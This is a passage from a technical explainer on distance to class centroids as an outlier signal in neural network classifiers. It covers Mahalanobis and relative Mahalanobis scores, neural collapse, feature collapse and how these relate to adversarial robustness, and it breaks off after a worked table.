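# Distance to class centroids as an outlier signal in neural network classifiers, and whether it tracks robustness

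## What is a class centroid, and what does distance to it measure?

A class centroid is the mean of the feature vectors that a neural network computes for the training examples of one class. A feature vector is the list of numbers the network turns an input into. In a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and trucks, for example, the cat centroid is the mean feature vector of all the cat pictures in the training set. A new picture whose feature vector is far from both centroids doesn't resemble the typical cat or the typical truck, at least in the respects that the network measures. Engineers can use that distance as an outlier score. When it exceeds a set limit, the system can reject the prediction and either pass the picture to a person or give no answer.

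In its simplest form, the score needs no retraining and only one stored vector per class. It is mainly used to detect kinds of input that the classifier never learned, but researchers have also connected it with robustness, meaning how much someone must alter an input before the prediction changes. That connection is harder to state precisely, partly because researchers use the same term for several different claims.

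### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The feature vector is usually the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and in common image classifiers it has hundreds of entries or more. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) writes the network up to this point as an encoder $h$, which turns an image $x$ into features $h(x)$. The final, linear layer computes the logits, one raw score per class, as $Wh(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ has one constant per class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers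 that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the prediction.

A space with hundreds of dimensions can't be drawn, so this example uses a toy network with two features and two classes, truck and cat. The truck logit is the first feature, and the cat logit is the second. A photograph with the feature vector (2, 4) therefore gets a logit of 2 for truck and 4 for cat. Softmax converts these into probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, so the network predicts "cat".

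### Class means, k-means and prototypes

Suppose the training set contains three cats, with feature vectors (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), and three trucks, at (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 0). Averaging each coordinate puts the cat centroid at (2, 5) and the truck centroid at (6, 1). This calculation needs the class labels, and it makes most sense if each class forms one clump. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new conditions, states that detection by Mahalanobis distance assumes this. Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training features vary little. The assumption is often reasonable, because long training tends to gather features at their class means, an effect called neural collapse.

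The k-means algorithm finds centres without labels. Given the six points and the number of clusters, here two, it repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. If the centres start on two of the cats, (1, 4) and (2, 6), all three trucks are nearer to (1, 4) in the first round, so they join that cat's cluster, and its mean moves to (4.75, 1.75). The other two cats form a cluster with its mean at (2.5, 5.5). In the second round, the cat at (1, 4) is nearer to (2.5, 5.5) and joins that cluster. The means are now (2, 5) and (6, 1), no point changes cluster any more, and the algorithm stops. No round can raise the total squared distance between points and their centres, but a bad choice of starting centres can leave k-means stuck at a poor solution.

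Here the k-means centroids coincide with the class centroids, but they don't always. Suppose half the cats were daylight photographs with features around (0, 5) and half were night photographs around (4, 9). The class centroid would be at (2, 7), possibly with no cat near it, while k-means with three clusters would normally put one centre in each clump of cats and one among the trucks. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, describe k-means on a network's features and measure a point's "outlierness" by its squared distance to a centre.

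A prototype, by contrast, is a reference point that the network learns. Training starts from a guess, such as (3, 3) for cats, and adjusts it along with the weights to reduce the training loss. The prototype can end up wherever it helps separate the classes, for example at (0, 8), beyond all the actual cat points.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, uses "centroid" and "prototype" for the same point. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, reserve "prototype" for an input that maps exactly to a centroid. They derive the centroids in their main theorem from the weights of the last layer, not by averaging, and prove that a softmax classifier always picks the class whose centroid, in this sense, is nearest. In the toy network, one valid choice of these centroids is (0,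 1) for cat and (1, 0) for truck, far from the class means. So although the paper's title may suggest otherwise, the theorem does not show that an ordinary classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

### From a distance to a decision

A threshold turns the score into a detector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such detectors, write the rule as follows: flag the input if its score reaches a value λ, and accept it otherwise. With straight-line distance and a threshold of 3, three new inputs to the toy network look like this:

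| Feature vector | Prediction (softmax probability) | Distance to cat centroid | Distance to truck centroid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 4) | cat (0.88) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| (9, 5) | truck (0.98) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| (4, 3.5) | truck (0.62) | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The detector accepts (2, 4) and flags (9, 5), even though softmax gives (9, 5) the higher probability. For (4, 3.5), the result depends on which centroid the detector uses. The nearest centroid is the cat's, 2.5 away, so a detector that uses the nearest centroid accepts the input. The predicted class is truck, whose centroid is 3.2 away, so a detector that uses the predicted class flags it. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a detector that relies only on this kind of disagreement. It accepts an animal photograph only when the classifier's prediction matches the nearest class mean, and it needs no threshold.

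A common way to set the outlier threshold is to accept a fixed share, often 95%, of normal inputs held back from training. Hess and colleagues instead use a fixed cutoff on the score $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the centroid. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. They call an input an outlier when its score for the predicted class is below one divided by the number of classes, which is the lowest value the top softmax probability can take. With ten classes, the cutoff is 0.1, or a distance of about 1.5. This cutoff works because they also retrain the network to bring training features close to their centroids. In a network where normal inputs lie 20 units from their centroids, the same cutoff would flag every input as an outlier.

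### What the signal should catch

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. Typically, it shows an object from a class that the classifier was not trained to recognize. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition requires nearly all of the OOD source's probability to fall where the training distribution has almost none. They also distinguish between near and far OOD data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, pictures of bottles and apples are near, and pictures of digits and textures are far.

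Corruptions are untargeted degradations of an input. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, assembled 15 types, including defocus blur, snow and JPEG artefacts, at five severities each. Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag them. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as normal because it is still a dog, so flagging it is a false alarm in their evaluation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted images as outliers, so it counts flagging them as correct.

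NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to any class they choose, often with only a minimal alteration. A person still sees the original class in the altered picture. Many attacks succeed if the classifier picks any wrong class.

The remaining errors are plain mistakes, in which the classifier mislabels an ordinary, untampered picture from the same source as its training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated detecting mistakes and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems, and later results support this distinction. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting mistakes. On convolutional networks, scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the OOD data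 grew more distant from the training data.

### Grading a detector

The AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal input. If the score is the distance to the centroid, three normal inputs might have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two outliers might have scores of 3 and 5. The outlier at 5 scores higher than all three normal inputs and the outlier at 3 scores higher than two, which makes five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

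FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. If that threshold accepts 19 of 20 normal pictures and 4 of 10 outliers, FPR95 is 40%. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose 90 of 100 normal inputs lie at distance 1, the other 10 at distance 4, and every outlier at distance 3. The AUROC is 0.90, which is fairly good. But a threshold that accepts 95 of the normal inputs must be at least 4, so it also accepts every outlier, and FPR95 is 100%.

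Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, so their figures for this measure aren't always comparable. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the convention just given, with normal inputs as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues make outliers the positive class, so their figure is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. For the example above, that gives 10% instead of 100%.

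A correctly calculated distance can still give a low AUROC. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' features were close to those of cats. Li and colleagues conclude that distance in feature space measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from a different source. Centroid distance measures the same thing whether it is used for robustness or for OOD detection.

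### Robust predictions and robust models

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at a point $x$ as the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the prediction for } x + r \text{ differs from that for } x.$$

$\Delta(x)$ describes a single prediction, which need not be correct. To measure a whole classifier's robustness, they divide $\Delta(x)$ by the size of the image and average over many images. For two ImageNet classifiers of the time, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, their search algorithm found label-changing alterations that averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's size. The search can overshoot the true minimum, so the real figures may be smaller.

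Models are more often graded by robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, defines it as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. A standard limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Evaluators can't check every such alteration, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in that ranking has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Robustness to corruptions is a milder test because evaluators average accuracy over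 the corrupted images rather than searching for the worst case.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Distance to the centroid tracks robustness" can mean at least three things:

1. Adversarial inputs land far from the centroids, so a distance threshold can catch them.
2. Ordinary inputs that lie far from their centroid are easier to misclassify, so distance shows which predictions are fragile before anyone attacks.
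3. Models whose classes form tighter clusters are harder to fool.

Testing claim 1 means attacking a network and measuring where the altered inputs end up, whereas claim 2 is about where inputs start. Suppose an attacker picks a cat picture far from the cat centroid and easily gets the network to misclassify it by moving its features to (6, 1), the truck centroid. This fits claim 2 but contradicts claim 1, because the altered picture looks like a perfect truck when judged by distance. Claim 1 can also hold without claim 2, if attacks move inputs far from every centroid regardless of where they started.

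Claim 3 compares networks, so a pattern inside one network provides little evidence about it. If we halve every feature in the toy network and double the last layer's weights, all predictions stay the same and every attack works exactly as before, but the clusters are twice as tight. Even after correcting for scale, a tiny change of pixels may move the features a long way in a network with compact classes. Claim 1 doesn't support claim 3 either, because a detector that catches every attacked input leaves the classifier's own predictions as wrong as they were.

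Hess and colleagues suggest that images vulnerable to a single-pixel change probably lie further from their centroid, which is claim 2. Their main experiment, however, bears on claim 3. It compares ordinary networks with networks retrained to pull features towards the class means, and counts how many images an attacker can flip to another class in each. The retrained networks could have fewer flipped images even if, in both kinds of network, the flipped images were not the ones far from their centroids.

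## Why might distance say more than softmax confidence?

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, and those gaps can keep growing as a feature vector moves away from all the training data. For example, a toy network might have two features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and class centroids at the same two points. An input with features (1, 0) is on the first centroid and has logits of 1 and −1, so the first class gets a probability of about 0.88. An input at (10, 0) has logits of 10 and −10 and a probability of almost exactly 1, although it is 9 units from the nearest centroid. Moving parallel to the decision boundary does not change the logits, so an input at (1, 50) still gets about 0.88 despite being 50 units from the first centroid.

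Distance to the nearest centroid easily distinguishes these three inputs. The argument applies to real networks if they also stay confident far from the data and map unfamiliar inputs to unfamiliar features. There is good evidence that they stay confident, but they often map unfamiliar inputs to familiar features.

### Confidence far from the data

De Vries, Memisevic and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning Vector Quantization*, made this argument early and built a classifier around it. They replaced softmax with one learned prototype per class and calculated confidence as the difference between the distances to the two nearest prototypes, divided by the sum of those distances. Distances of 1 and 5 give a confidence of 4/6, or 0.67. If the input moves away and both distances grow by 100, the difference is still 4 but the sum is 206, so confidence drops to 0.02.

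They then fed 10,000 images of random noise to networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The softmax network was mostly as confident about the noise as about real digits, unlike the prototype network. The noise was extreme, with pixel values from −10 to 10, so this was an easy test. Starting from noise, 100 steps of optimization also produced images that the prototype network classified with confidence above 0.99, though these images looked somewhat like digits.

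Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, and most image classifiers of the time used it. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in a single region for good, and the gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $j$ is

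$$\alpha\,(V_i - V_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j).$$

If no two rows of $V$ are identical, the first term is nonzero for almost every $x$, so the gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$. One logit becomes arbitrarily larger than all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to make softmax less confident, doesn't prevent this because the gap still grows without limit.

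Centroid distance works as an outlier signal wherever this theorem applies. The logits are a linear function of the features, so if the logits grow without limit, the features must too, and so must their distance from every centroid.

But pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They also prove a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point. Far from all the training data, such a network gives each of $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. This guarantee is about distance between inputs, whereas centroid distance compares features. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

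### Softmax as assignment to the nearest centroid

As mentioned earlier, Hess and colleagues prove that softmax always picks the nearest of a set of centroids built from the last layer's weights. Write $h$ for the feature vector, $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$, $c$ for the number of classes and $d$ for the number of features. Their Theorem 1 covers networks with $d \geq c - 1$. It states that there are points $z_1, \dots, z_c$, all equally far from the origin, such that

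$$\arg\max_k h^\top w_k = \arg\min_k \|h - z_k\|^2.$$

The proof looks for one vector $v$ that makes all the shifted weights $z_k = w_k + v$ equally long. Setting $\|w_1 + v\|^2 = \|w_l + v\|^2$ and cancelling $\|v\|^2$ gives one linear equation for each of the other classes:

$$2(w_1 - w_l)^\top v = \|w_l\|^2 - \|w_1\|^2.$$

(The paper prints the right-hand side with the opposite sign, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Shifting the weights by $v$ adds the same number, $h^\top v$, to every logit, so neither the prediction nor the softmax probabilities change. The squared distance to $z_k$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2h^\top z_k + \|z_k\|^2$. Its first and last terms are the same for every class, so the class with the largest $h^\top z_k$ also has the nearest $z_k$.

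For example, if the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the shift $v = (-1, 1)$ turns them into (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which both have length √5. With the original weights, an input with features (1, 2) gets logits of 3 and 2, so the classifier predicts class 1. The input's squared distances to the shifted weights are 2 and 4, so class 1 is also the nearest.

The condition $d \geq c - 1$ guarantees that the equations have a solution only if the weight differences $w_1 - w_l$ are also linearly independent. Three weight vectors on one line, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), cannot be shifted to equal length, because no circle passes through three points on a line. Trained weights will rarely line up so exactly, so this is more a gap in the proof than a practical problem. The theorem also leaves out the constants that most networks add to their logits. Hess and colleagues account for them by giving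 every input an extra feature that always equals 1.

Multiplying a feature vector by any positive number scales all the products $h^\top z_k$ by the same factor, so the prediction stays the same. Each class therefore occupies a cone that starts at the origin. The prediction depends on which cone the features fall in, not on their distance from the origin, but an outlier score could use that distance too.

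However, the theorem does not provide such a score. It covers only the assignment step of k-means, not the step that moves the centres, so the $z_k$ need not lie near the data. As Hess and colleagues note, features that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so no input can be mapped to a point like (−1, 2).

The scale of the centroids is also arbitrary. Multiplying every $z_k$ by the same positive number leaves all predictions unchanged but can reverse the order of the distances. In the example, the inputs (1, 2) and (10, 5) both belong to class 1. They are 1.4 and 8.9 units from its centroid at (2, 1), so the second looks like the outlier. If we multiply the centroids by five, class 1's centroid moves to (10, 5), and the second input is at distance 0 while the first is at 9.5. The classifier is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to determine which input is more unusual. For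 that we need centroids calculated from data, and Hess and colleagues switch to class means when they retrain their networks.

### Neural collapse

Class centroids have a definite position, since they are averages of features that the network actually produces. But an ordinary classifier never uses them, so it isn't obvious that they should have anything to do with its predictions. Neural collapse provides the link. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network already classifies essentially every training image correctly. With $\mu_c$ for the centroid of class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the average of all training features and $C$ for the number of classes, they found four tendencies:

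- **NC1:** The features of each class gather at their centroid, so variation within classes shrinks towards zero.
- **NC2:** The centred centroids $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which means 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten.
- **NC3:** The weight vector of each class lines up with its centred centroid, up to a common scale.
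- **NC4:** The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest centroid.

NC2 and NC3 make the weight vectors equally long, so Hess and colleagues' proof needs no shift. The centroids in their proof become the centred class centroids, up to a scale set by the data. This is the best theoretical reason to measure distance to class means. But collapse doesn't make softmax confidence reliable. The toy network at the start of this section is perfectly collapsed if all its training features lie on the two centroids, and it still assigns a probability of almost 1 at (10, 0).

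Papyan and colleagues observed these tendencies with three network designs on seven image datasets. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracked simpler, fully connected networks on four datasets. The network and the nearest-centroid rule disagreed on roughly 90% of training images before training and on fewer than 0.1% by the end.

Collapse is often incomplete, even on training data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. On that subset, images are spread more widely around their class centroid than the centroids are around each other. Some networks also have too few feature dimensions for NC2. Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that the even arrangement of $C$ classes needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions,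 and ViT-B, a widely used image model, has only 768 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The bigger limitation is that all these measurements concern the training set, while a detector works on new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish two ways collapse might extend to new images. In the strong form, every new image lands on the centroid of its correct class. They argue that this is practically impossible, because even a network trained on ten examples would then have to classify as well as any classifier could. In the weak form, every new image lands on one of a few fixed points, possibly the wrong one.

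In experiments with several networks on five datasets, within-class variation never became negligible on the test images. When the CIFAR-10 training set was increased from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test features became tighter and training features looser. This fits a result in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), which bounds the gap between the within-class variance of the training images and that of the whole population. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of images per class, so halving it takes four times as many images. Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that a certain three-layer network can reach both NC1 and a vanishing test loss, but their proof applies only to data with well-separated classes.

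It isn't clear that complete collapse on test images is desirable for outlier detection. If every normal input sat exactly on a centroid, any unfamiliar input that landed elsewhere would stand out. But under weak collapse, a cat misclassified as a truck would be at distance 0 from the truck centroid, so distance would no longer separate reliable predictions from mistakes.

Collapse also destroys information. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to separate animals from objects, with five kinds of each. If all its features fall on two points, no later classifier can use them to recognize the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy. In their experiments, networks with more collapse on the training set did worse when retrained for a finer task. Collapse could also remove the differences that would have shown an input to be unfamiliar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026)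 cites an earlier finding that features close to neural collapse make outliers harder to separate, whereas Kim and Yoon use a relaxed version of neural collapse to explain why distance-based detection works. These positions are compatible because tight classes make it easier to detect outliers whose features fall between classes, but not those whose features fall inside one.

### Feature collapse

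The main objection to centroid distance is that an unfamiliar input may have the same features as a familiar class. Researchers call this feature collapse, which is different from neural collapse, a phenomenon that concerns the training data. Suppose each input consists of two numbers and the network's only feature is the first. All training cats are near (1, 0) and all training trucks are near (−1, 0), so the first number is enough to tell them apart. A new input at (1, 100) is far from both classes, yet its feature is 1 and its distance to the cat centroid is 0. Softmax can't detect it either, because the logits depend on the same feature.

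Ordinary training does not prevent a network from giving distant inputs similar features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the distance between two inputs has no fixed relation to the distance between their features. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a two-dimensional example in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points, and it mapped the whole plane onto a line. A point far from both clouds ended up among the features of one class.

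The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, which had almost the same features as cats, are an example with real images. In a further experiment, they estimated how much of the problem comes from the features rather than the distance formula. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier couldn't clearly separate the two groups on the harder sets of outliers. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which goes a little too far because a nonlinear classifier might have done better. Still, the result suggests that a better distance formula could bring only limited improvement.

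Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to expect the problem when all training images come from one domain, such as microscope images of tissue. They model training as a trade-off between keeping information about the class and discarding all other information. The features that mark an image as tissue are the same for every class, so they don't help with classification, and the paper proves that the ideal solution keeps no information about them. The theorem describes a tendency, because real training doesn't compress this thoroughly and they did not measure the lost information directly.

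Their experiments used a network trained on images of colon tissue to detect images from other domains, including street numbers and ordinary photographs. To catch 95% of those, a detector based on softmax confidence had to reject 53.0% of normal tissue images on average, compared with 12.5% for one based on Mahalanobis distance. The distance-based detector still had to reject 27.7% of normal images to catch handwritten digits, which no person would confuse with tissue.

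### Limits on shrinking and stretching

The usual reply to feature collapse is to constrain the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. A network $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$L_1\|x - y\| \leq \|f(x) - f(y)\| \leq L_2\|x - y\|.$$

The lower limit ensures that inputs that are far apart get different features. The upper limit, the Lipschitz constant, stops a small change to the input from moving the features far.

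*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) applied this idea to centroid distance in a method called DUQ. DUQ uses running averages of each class's features as centroids, predicts the class whose centroid is nearest, and treats the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. A penalty during training discourages the output from reacting too little or too much to changes in the input. The penalty is only a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report that it is sensitive to its weight.

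They prefer a method that combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual connection adds a block's input back to its output, so the block computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Spectral normalization rescales the weights to limit how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by a factor of at most $L < 1$, it can cancel at most that share of the original distance, so

$$(1 - L)\|x - y\| \leq \|f(x) - f(y)\| \leq (1 + L)\|x - y\|.$$

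With $L = 0.5$, two inputs 100 units apart remain at least 50 units apart after one block. But the limits multiply from block to block, so after ten such blocks the guaranteed minimum distance is only about 0.1 units.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as outliers. They fed the features into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint, which is chance, and 0.959 with it. The two networks also had different designs, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also prove that their training objective encourages feature collapse, so an ordinary classifier without the constraint may score higher than theirs did. With the same two designs, a second method's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958.

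The theory behind the constraint has a serious gap. Smith and colleagues prove that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz, and nearly every image classifier reduces the number of dimensions. A network that turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features has, at any image where it is differentiable, at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many such steps can add up to a large change in the image while the features barely change. The theorem still allows a network to preserve distances among natural photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible images, but an outlier detector also has to handle the rest of that space.

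Smith and colleagues recover part of the guarantee. When a network shrinks an image, it mainly loses fine detail. They show that, under certain conditions, residual blocks with spectral normalization preserve distances between blurred versions of the images. Images with different broad shapes should therefore keep different features, but images that differ only in fine texture may not. They could not prove that the conditions hold through all the layers of a network.

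*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) cites Smith and colleagues' analysis to support the claim that spectral normalization makes networks bi-Lipschitz, but the analysis establishes less than that. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes the property. It also tries appending the raw input to the features, which guarantees the lower limit because two inputs are then at least as far apart in the combined vector as they were originally.

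But distance between raw images is a poor measure of how different they are. If we move a striped pattern sideways by one stripe, almost every pixel changes but the picture looks the same. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalization depends on straight-line distance between inputs, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. A classifier is useful partly because it ignores irrelevant differences, and a lower limit forces it to retain some of them. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the constraints did reduce feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. But in one test with coloured digits, forcing the network to encode colour made performance worse.

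Yang and colleagues instead measure distance in the features of a second network, trained on a wide variety of images but not on the narrow task. Averaged over ten of their datasets, this detector had to reject only 0.9% of normal images to catch 95% of those from other domains. To catch the same share of images from unknown classes in the same domain, it had to reject 79.7% of normal images, because the general-purpose features did not separate the fine categories. They therefore use the second network only to filter out images from other domains and leave the rest to a detector that uses the classifier's own features.

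## How is the distance calculated in practice?

Most centroid scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier. An engineer runs the training set through the network once, stores some statistics of the feature vectors, and compares each new input's features with them. The methods differ in which statistics they store and how they measure distance.

### Straight-line and cosine distance

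Write $h$ for the feature vector of a new input and $\mu_c$ for the centroid of class $c$. The simplest score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the nearest centroid:

$$\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|.$$

Cosine distance compares directions and ignores length:

$$\min_c \left(1 - \frac{h^\top \mu_c}{\|h\|\,\|\mu_c\|}\right).$$

If the cat centroid is at (2, 5), an input at (4, 10) has a Euclidean distance of 5.4 from it but a cosine distance of 0, because both vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both distances rank inputs in the same order.

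Both scores treat all directions in feature space alike, although features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the features of a class have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. A shift of 2 from the centroid is ordinary along the first axis but very unusual along the second, yet the Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases. Mahalanobis distance divides each shift by the standard deviation in its direction, which gives 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

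### The Mahalanobis score

The general formula uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each feature and, for each pair of features, how strongly they vary together. The squared distance to class $c$ is

$$M_c(h) = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

Many papers call this square the Mahalanobis distance, so the shifts in the example would score 1 and 16 instead of 1 and 4. Squaring doesn't change how a single distance ranks inputs, but it affects methods that add or subtract distances. The formulas below all use the square.

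Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into the standard detector. They calculate the class centroids, subtract from every training feature vector the centroid of its own class, and estimate one covariance matrix from all $N$ differences together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top.$$

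The outlier score is the smallest $M_c(h)$ over all classes. (Lee and colleagues use its negative, as a confidence score.)

All classes share one matrix because of a link between softmax and Gaussian distributions. Suppose the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean but the same $\Sigma$, and all classes are equally common. The density of class $c$ at $h$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 M_c(h))$, and by Bayes' rule the probability of class $c$ is

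$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(-\tfrac12 M_c(h))}{\sum_k \exp(-\tfrac12 M_k(h))}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$M_c(h) = h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the fraction, leaving a softmax classifier with weights $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and constants $b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the first term would not cancel and the logits would not be linear in $h$.

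An outlier detector needs the term that cancels in the softmax, because that term grows as features move away from the origin, whichever class they resemble.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but features that are not Gaussian can also lead to one. Lee and colleagues therefore write only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As support, they show that picking the class with the smallest $M_c(h)$ is about as accurate as softmax on three image datasets. This is limited evidence for using the distance to detect outliers, because classification only requires the right class to be the nearest, while outlier detection also requires the size of the distance to be meaningful.

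### Subtracting what all classes have in common

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at how the individual directions contribute to the score. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions in which the features vary independently of each other, at least in the sense of being uncorrelated. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$ and $l_j$ is the input's shift in that direction, then

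$$M_c(h) = \sum_j \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

For normal inputs, each term averages about 1, whatever the variance in its direction. A direction that doesn't separate outliers from normal inputs therefore counts as much as one that does. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, Ren and colleagues found that the two groups differed in the 120 directions with the largest variance and hardly at all in the rest. Their network has 640 features, so the other 520 directions mostly add noise. If the features were Gaussian, the sum of those 520 terms would have a standard deviation of about 32, enough to hide a modest difference in the first 120.

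Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class. It has the overall mean $\mu_0$ and the overall covariance $\Sigma_0$. The new score subtracts the squared distance to this background distribution, $M_0(h)$:

$$\min_c \left[M_c(h) - M_0(h)\right].$$

Apart from constants, this compares how probable the features are under the nearest class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole.

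For example, suppose two equally common classes have centroids at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both features. Over the whole training set, the first feature has a variance of 10 because the class centroids differ in that feature, while the second still has a variance of 1.

| Features | Nearest class, $M_c$ | Background, $M_0$ | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
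| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 30) | 900 | 900.9 | −0.9 |

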